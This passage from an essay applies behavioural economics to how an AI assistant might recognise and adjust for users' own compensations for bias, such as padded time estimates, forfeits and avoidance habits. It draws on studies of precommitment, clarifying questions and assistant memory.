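That 31 per cent is probably closer to the residual bias, which remains after people compensate, than to the raw bias. Participants presumably kept whatever habits they already had, such as leaving the phone in another room, so the limits could only reduce use that those habits had missed. Someone who already had her use under control could leave the limits alone. An optional tool is therefore a fairly gentle way to measure residual bias, because each person decides how much correction to apply, but it provides little information about what people were already doing to compensate.

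Making predictions takes only a few minutes, but it can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. A translator who writes down a forecast each week and sees it fail will learn about her bias and may start padding to compensate.

### Paying for a restriction

The two women in the gym example differed in whether they wanted a forfeit, and in theory the same test should distinguish between real people. Carrera and colleagues offered gym members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough. The conditional offer can never pay more, so a person who chooses it seems to want the pressure. When it required 8 visits in four weeks, 64 per cent of members chose it, compared with 49 per cent for 12 visits and 32 per cent for 16.

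But Carrera, Royer and colleagues also offered $80 on condition that members went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and 27 to 34 per cent accepted. Presumably few gym members need help to exercise less. In the later version of the paper (2021), they report that about half of the people who committed to more visits also committed to fewer. Members who learned about their own overestimates became less likely to commit to more visits, although they were now more aware of their problem. Carrera and colleagues conclude that acceptance is partly noise, because people misjudge what an offer is worth to them. They estimate that people who accepted a contract for more visits lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 on average.

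An assistant that finds a forfeit in someone's accounts therefore can't be sure that it is a considered safeguard. It is more likely to be one if the person would commit to more visits but refuse to commit to fewer. If the figure of one half also applies to the 12-visit contract, about a quarter of the members fit this description. Repeated behaviour is also less likely to be random error. Someone who took a detour by mistake on 30 per cent of days, independently each time, would take it five days running only about once in 400 weeks. But a habit could produce the same run even if the original reason for the detour no longer applied.

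People can make a sincere commitment and still judge its terms badly. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes designed their own savings plans and chose the penalty for missing a payment. Of those who signed up, 55 per cent defaulted and lost money. One possible explanation is that the penalties were too small to change their behaviour, as with the gym forfeit that was below its threshold. An assistant that saw someone paying such a penalty every month might reasonably conclude that it should be cancelled, even though the person may need a larger one.

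People may also commit themselves for reasons other than expecting a lapse. *Conquering the inner couch potato* found that participants' use of precommitment was better explained as an attempt to raise their own motivation than as a defence against a future failure of will. People who often precommitted when a task required effort also tended to do so when it required waiting, but the correlation was only 0.35. So the fact that someone locks up her savings is only weak evidence that the empty slot in her calendar is a safeguard.

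### Suspending the compensation

Opticians and eye doctors have a standard way to find a hidden compensation. A long-sighted eye at rest is too weak to bring distant objects into focus. Young people can often compensate by tightening the focusing muscle inside the eye, without knowing it. They may read the chart well and show little wrong on an ordinary test, though the constant effort can cause headaches. So the examiner uses drops that relax the muscle for a few hours and then measures the eye again.

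Suppose the ordinary test finds that a child needs a lens of one dioptre (the unit of lens strength), and the test with drops finds that she needs four. Her raw error is four, the muscle supplies three and the residual is one. If she wears the full four dioptres while the muscle still supplies three, the total correction is three dioptres too strong and distant things blur, so examiners often prescribe less than the full amount for a child whose eyes are straight. If the effort of focusing turns one eye inwards, they usually prescribe the full amount because they want the muscle to stop working. They need both measurements because the glasses may change what the muscle does.

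The test leaves the child with some blurred reading and sensitivity to light, typically for the rest of the day, but it shows what watching her read could not. It is acceptable because her parents agree to it, someone is in charge, the effect wears off on its own, and nothing important depends on her near vision that afternoon.

Few tests of a safeguard are this safe. Asking the translator to estimate twenty old jobs quickly, when no client or schedule depends on her answers, would test her padding almost as safely. It is less clear whether testing a pause before opening Instagram is worthwhile. With the figures used earlier, the pause takes two minutes a day and prevents an extra hour of scrolling if it still works. If there is an even chance that it does, the user would lose 28 minutes on average by switching it off for a day. If the test showed that the pause had stopped working, she would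 save two minutes on every later day. Given the even chance, that is an average saving of one minute a day, so the test would take about four weeks to make up the lost time. A real test would need more than one day, because people's phone use varies too much from day to day.

The harm may also continue after the test ends. Allcott and colleagues found that people who were temporarily paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. If so, a week without the pause could leave a user with a stronger habit than she had before.

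Some safeguards should never be suspended as an experiment. A gambler who leaves his bank cards at home could lose his savings in one evening if he carried them, and someone who has stopped drinking may not be able to stop again if they start. No saving of time or effort would justify that risk, so the assistant should assume such safeguards are necessary and leave them alone. The same caution applies when a safeguard wouldn't return by itself. For example, if a translator stops keeping Friday afternoons free, a client may get used to booking them.

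Secret tests are worse than open ones, even when little is at stake, because a person who doesn't know that her safeguard is off can't take other precautions. Open tests are less accurate, since someone who knows she is being tested may behave unusually well for a week, but an honest assistant has to accept that. It can make up some of the lost accuracy by looking at days when the safeguard failed for other reasons, such as a closed road or a dead battery. It can also look at breaks from the safeguard that the person chose herself, as long as it takes into account that she may have chosen them because she was already tempted.

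## Asking the person and deciding how much to correct

An assistant can often learn about a person's compensation more easily by asking than by suspending the compensation to see what happens. But questions take time, answers can be wrong, and many corrections are too minor to discuss. The following procedure is one way to decide when to ask and what to do next. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Notice a possible bias or a piece of friction, but don't act on it yet.
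2. Consider whether what looks like a bias or an obstacle could be a correction or a safeguard.
3. Check the person's instructions, notes and history for an answer.
4. Ask her, if her answer could change the decision and enough is at stake.
5. Choose the form of the intervention, and fit its size to the residual bias.
6. Tell her what is changing and how to undo it.
7. Watch the final result, such as how long the job took.
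8. Reduce or withdraw the correction if the average error changes sign.

### A padded estimate and a full inbox

Suppose the translator enters fifteen hours for a job. People tend to underestimate how long work will take, but her figure may already include a margin, so her assistant checks her past jobs. If they took about as long as she said they would, it can leave the figure alone without asking her. If she is new and has no records, it asks whether the figure includes a margin. If she says she adds half, it keeps the fifteen hours and saves her answer.

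If her jobs later run three hours over on average, the assistant suggests adding three hours, not another half. If they then start to finish early on average, it suggests dropping the extra hours. One early finish isn't enough reason to drop them, because about half of all jobs finish early by chance even with a perfect schedule. A small overshoot takes many more jobs to detect than a large one. The assistant should warn her before it withdraws a correction, since she may have stopped adding her own margin.

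The inbox is harder because it has no correct size. Suppose someone asks her assistant to tidy her email, and it finds 2,000 unread messages. She has never opened 1,960 of them, which include 1,900 newsletters and notifications and 60 personal messages. She opened the other 40 and then marked them as unread, which suggests that they are reminders. The assistant leaves the reminders and personal messages alone and asks only whether it can archive newsletters more than a month old.

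The AI archives newsletters instead of deleting them, so a mistake is easy to reverse. No error can change sign here, so the AI watches for other evidence of harm, such as late replies or searches for messages it has moved. If the user keeps retrieving one sender's newsletters, the AI should put them all back and stop archiving that sender's newsletters.

### When a question is worth asking

In the earlier example of one correction for many people, everyone had a raw bias of ten, and half compensated fully while the rest did nothing. The best correction without asking was five for everyone, with a mean squared error of 25. Now suppose the assistant asks each person whether she compensates, and 80 per cent of the answers in each group are right.

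Of the people who say yes, 80 per cent have no residual bias and 20 per cent have a residual of ten. Their average residual is two, so the best correction for them is two. For the people who say no, it is eight. In both cases the mean squared error is

0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16

so asking reduces it by nine. An assistant that took every answer at face value would correct by either zero or ten, and would do less well:

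| Share of answers that are right | Error if the assistant allows for wrong answers | Error if it believes every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 60% | 24 | 40 |
| 80% | 16 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Believing every answer is worse than not asking at all unless more than three-quarters of the answers are right.

We can compare the gain from asking a question with the cost of the interruption if we measure both in dollars. Suppose an error of ten hours costs the translator $200 and the cost is proportional to the square of the error, so each squared hour costs $2. The question then saves her $18 on average for one job. If she needs a minute to answer and another ten to get back to work, and her time is worth $40 an hour, the interruption costs her about $7. If the raw bias were one hour instead of ten, the question would save her only 18 cents, a hundredth as much,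 because the cost depends on the square of the error.

The value of a question also depends on what the assistant could learn without asking it. If chance alone again gives her errors a standard deviation of five hours, the assistant could check whether the overrun on one finished job was closer to zero or to ten hours. Judging that way, it would be right 84 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the answers in the example. Asking about time estimates therefore helps mainly with the first job or two, but asking about a safeguard can stay useful for much longer, because ordinary walks would never show whether Beth is avoiding donuts or likes the street.

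Some questions aren't worth asking because no answer would change what the assistant should do. Suppose there is an even chance that a user's pause before Instagram still works, and that her opinion about this would be right 80 per cent of the time. If she says that it has stopped working, there is still a 20 per cent chance that it works. With the costs used earlier, removing the pause is worthwhile only if that chance is below one in thirty, so the assistant should keep the pause whatever she says. (If she asks to have it removed, that is her decision.)

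The bar is much lower for the translator's free Friday afternoon. In the earlier example, filling it always gained four hours but also lost eight if she needed the time. With the same even chance and the same reliability, she would say half the time that she won't need it. Filling it only in those weeks gains an average of 2.4 hours each time, so asking gains 1.2 hours a week overall.

### Research on clarifying questions

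The idea of weighing a question's value against the burden of asking it is older than language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it partly to design principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who recommended using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties about a user's goals while taking that burden into account.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REVOIR that compares asking a question with acting immediately for each request. It lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each meaning and estimates how good its next action would be after that answer. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading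 and answering, is better than the result of acting immediately.

In one test, a household agent had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the hidden preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in this task. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked.

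In another test, users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, and REVOIR then asked fewer questions because it often estimated that asking first would bring no benefit. But a language model played the users, with instructions to correct any answer that missed what the user meant. A real person has to notice a mistake before correcting it, so if the translator's assistant adds hours without telling her, she may never make the correction it relies on.

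The best time to ask the translator about her margin is probably when she enters the figure, before she turns to other work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the effect of an interruption depends on its timing, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. Checking her records first could also leave her free for other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention, and points out that while an agent searches for missing information on one task, the person is free to help with the others.

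Asking can have a side effect that these calculations leave out. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one response that met all the stated requirements and two that each failed to meet one requirement. For example, one response recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when it had to be installed within a week.

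| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but did not report more trust. They accepted 60 per cent of faulty responses when the fault concerned a part of the decision the chatbot had asked about, and 43 per cent when it concerned another part.

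People compensate for an assistant's mistakes by checking its responses, so the questions seem to have reduced that compensation. The responses also matched the preferences participants had just stated, which may explain some of the extra acceptance, but the faults were just as serious in both groups. If the translator's assistant asks about her margin and then adjusts her schedule, she may check the adjustment less carefully because it asked. Showing both figures side by side would at least make checking easier.

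### What an assistant remembers about a user

An assistant that asks about a margin in March should save the answer so that it doesn't have to ask again in April. But a saved answer can mislead if the assistant doesn't know how reliable it is, where it applies and whether it is still true. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *HabitusMem* that existing memory systems usually leave this information out, because they store what a user said or did rather than what it implies about the user now.

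Their own system writes a short record for each belief about the user, with its evidence, scope and status. For the translator, the belief might be that she adds half to her estimates, and the evidence would be her answer in March and twelve jobs that finished close to her figures. The scope would be translation, and the status would be active until she changes her habit. The system outperformed other memory systems on two benchmarks of how well agents follow users' changing preferences, but neither was designed to test whether a system can remember how someone compensates for a bias.

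The reason for a habit matters as much as the habit. *QUMem* (2026) warns that memories retrieved one at a time may each be relevant but together fail to explain why a user's situation changed. If a note records only that Beth avoids a street, an assistant could conclude that she dislikes it. If the note also records that she is avoiding the donut shop there, the assistant can respect the detour now and suggest the shorter route if the shop closes.

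Assistants may also apply a memory when it isn't relevant. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a request and one stored preference, and asked how the preference should affect the response. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to help her sleep. When the preference was irrelevant, people correctly ignored it 86 per cent of the time, but the models did so 6 to 38 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

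A similar mistake could lead an assistant to correct too little. If it remembers that the translator pads her estimates and assumes she has also padded the one for her first subtitling job, it will leave that estimate uncorrected even if it is an unpadded guess.

### What people can't report

A person may answer honestly and still be wrong about whether she is compensating. Rizzo and Whitman describe forms of self-regulation that people are unaware of, such as when thinking about a relative or colleague activates a goal. Part of the research they cite uses subliminal cues, and similar experiments have often failed to replicate. But a long-standing habit can be hard to report even when no subliminal cue is involved. If the padded figure is now the first that comes to the translator's mind, she may honestly say that she adds nothing.

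People's descriptions of their general habits can also be a poor guide to what they do. Of the 180 people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI. Yet participants in both groups accepted many of the faulty responses. Even when they later said they had noticed the specific fault, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24 per cent of the time. They may not have minded the fault, or may have noticed it only in hindsight.

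*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that language models can generally uncover a person's unstated preferences through conversation, though their success varies considerably between tasks. Preferences are probably easier to uncover than the size of a correction. The gym members described earlier, for example, were on average aware of only about a third of their present bias.

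Asking for figures is therefore better than asking for a self-assessment. The assistant could ask the translator for her first guess and for the figure she wants to schedule. If she says ten hours and fifteen hours, and the job takes fifteen, her raw bias was five hours and she corrected all of it. Her usual entries would show only that no error remained. The method fails if her first guess already includes an allowance for delays, and seeing both numbers every time may change her habit. The assistant should also avoid leading questions such as "You do allow for delays, don't you?", since someone who thinks she ought to allow for them may say yes even if she doesn't.

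### Letting the person take back her own correction

How easily the translator can withdraw her own margin depends on the form of the assistant's correction. Suppose that she enters twelve hours for a fifteen-hour job, having padded a guess of ten by a fifth. The assistant could respond in several ways:

| Form | What she sees | Can she take back her own margin? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A note that her recent jobs ran about three hours over | Yes, before anything changes | She ignores it or reacts too strongly |
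| Suggestion | An offer to schedule fifteen hours instead of twelve | Yes, before she accepts | She accepts without checking |
| Visible adjustment | Fifteen hours, labelled as her twelve plus three | Yes, if she reads the label | She overlooks it |
| Silent adjustment | Fifteen hours | Only if she works out what happened | Both corrections continue |

Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* distinguishes educative nudges, such as warnings and reminders, from architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment in a savings plan. Educative nudges can still lead to overcorrection, even though they leave any correction to the person. Petty and colleagues' careful readers overcorrected after only a warning. A note that people in general underestimate could lead someone who already pads her estimates enough to add a second margin. A note about her own recent jobs is less likely to do so.

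There is a reasonable case for silent adjustment. A correction of three hours is right only if the translator keeps adding her own two. If she sees the extra hours and stops padding, she will enter ten and get thirteen, which is two hours short. If she doesn't know about them, she will probably keep padding, and the schedule will be right.

But that works only while her habit stays the same, and she would be unprepared if the assistant stopped adding its share. She also couldn't object if the assistant was wrong. If the adjustment is visible, the assistant can avoid the problem by asking her either to keep adding her usual amount or to enter her first guess and let it add the whole margin.

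### Does asking answer Rizzo and Whitman's objection?

Rizzo and Whitman concluded that policymakers lack so much of the necessary knowledge that nobody should presume their interventions improve people's lives. In *Hayekian behavioral economics* (2021), Sunstein offered a way around this kind of objection, though he mentioned Rizzo and Whitman only in a footnote. He proposed looking at what people choose when they are in a good position to judge. His five questions cover what people choose when they are consistent, informed, choosing actively, free of particular biases, and able to pay attention to everything relevant. In a debate recorded in the Cato Institute's *Hayekian Behavioral Economics*, he accepted Hayek's view that planners are fallible but said choosers sometimes lack information too.

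Rizzo and Whitman replied that answering the questions requires the very knowledge that is missing. For example, people who understand finance well also tend to earn more, so their joining a pension plan doesn't show that a poorer person would want to join if she understood finance equally well. A person may still have other biases after a policymaker removes one. People who take a default option as a recommendation can reasonably let it influence them, though Sunstein might treat it as irrelevant to a good choice.

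They also discuss Sunstein's main example, fuel economy rules for cars. Allcott and Knittel gave people clear information about fuel costs and tested whether they understood it, but found no significant effect on which cars they bought. Rizzo and Whitman think the buyers may simply have cared more about other features, such as legroom or acceleration. They acknowledge that other biases could also explain the result, and part of their point is that a planner would have to rule those out. In a rejoinder, *Come on, man! On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein said that one of his purposes was to unify earlier research under a general framework, and that the questions were meant to discipline it.

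Sunstein's test, applied to one person over time, gives a good reason to respect compensations. The translator chose her margin after seeing how her jobs turned out, and Beth chose her detour before she could smell the donuts. Both were arguably better able to judge then than they would be at a busier or more tempting moment. Rizzo and Whitman would still raise Besharov's doubt about which of two conflicting preferences is the right one. This doubt is serious in Beth's case but hardly matters for the translator, because her finishing times show whether her margin is right.

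Measuring each user's own errors also deals with much of the objection about differences between people, provided the assistant has a target to measure those errors against. Rizzo and Whitman cite a study by Stango and Zinman in which 29 per cent of people were present-biased about money, while 37 per cent were future-biased, meaning they gave the future too much weight. An assistant that corrected everyone for impatience would push more of these people the wrong way than the right way. Demographic data wouldn't help much, because people differed more within groups than between them.

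With a known target, the assistant doesn't need to know how a person's biases interact either, because the final error reflects their combined effect. It also reflects any help the person has had from others. Rizzo and Whitman note that people often discuss decisions with family and friends, and that groups tend to reduce biases. The translator might show a colleague her estimate before entering it. Her assistant wouldn't know this, but it could still tell from her record how much correction the estimate needed.

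An assistant can largely avoid the objection when it can soon compare the result with a known target, as with time estimates. It can do so much less when the target depends on what the person really wants, as with potato chips or time on Instagram. Asking her helps, but she can't put everything she knows into words, and her answer may change with her mood. In such cases the assistant should intervene more gently. Rizzo and Whitman themselves say that more coercive policies need more justification, and a suggestion she can decline needs less than a change she doesn't see.

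Even an assistant that knows enough may not use that knowledge for her benefit. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines can respect people's autonomy while helping them overcome their biases. But in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) warns that self-interested actors could use the same technology to exploit those biases. If a shop pays for a purchasing assistant, the assistant's makers have a reason to treat a customer's hesitation as needless, even if her answers show that it isn't.

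Some people won't want to answer questions about their margins. Sunstein argues that respecting a person's freedom includes respecting her wish not to make a choice. The translator could reasonably give her assistant her unpadded guess and let it add the margin, if she accepts depending on it.

### Weak, excessive and harmful workarounds

An assistant that never interferes with a person's compensation also does harm. In the half-and-half example, leaving everyone alone was as bad as correcting everyone in full. Rizzo and Whitman note in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club* that the economist Bryan Caplan, who agrees with them on most policy questions, questions how common and effective self-correction is.

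A person who compensates too much errs in the opposite direction from the original bias. Suppose the translator doubles her guesses, so she enters twenty hours for a job that takes fifteen. An assistant that accepts her figure leaves five hours unused each time, and one that adds 50% to it schedules thirty hours. A better assistant would show her that her last dozen jobs took about a quarter less time than she entered, and ask whether she wants the spare time. She might want it if she would lose a client by missing a deadline.

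If a safeguard is too weak, strengthening it often makes more sense than removing it. An assistant could move unfinished tasks to the top of an overfull inbox, or ask someone who keeps paying a small forfeit whether she wants a larger one.

Other safeguards work, but their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. Suppose the translator needed her free Friday afternoon in only four of the last twenty weeks. If that rate continues, filling it would give her four hours of paid work and cause 1.6 hours of trouble on average. The assistant has good reason to suggest that she offer the afternoon to clients, at least in weeks with few jobs due. She may still refuse because she values the peace of mind, which the calculation leaves out.

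A few rules are harmful even when they work as the person intended. Someone with an eating disorder may ask for help keeping a rule that she must skip meals after eating dessert. The rule looks like a safeguard, but helping her keep it would help make her ill. The assistant should decline and encourage her to get medical help. It would usually fit a correction to the person's goal, but it shouldn't here because her goal is part of the illness.

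Developers may find it easier to notice when an assistant interferes too much than when it defers too much. A user who loses a client because the assistant filled her Friday will probably complain, but a user who has kept her Fridays free for years without needing to may not realize what she has missed. An assistant could therefore ask a user about her burdensome safeguards, perhaps once a year, and show her how often she has needed them.
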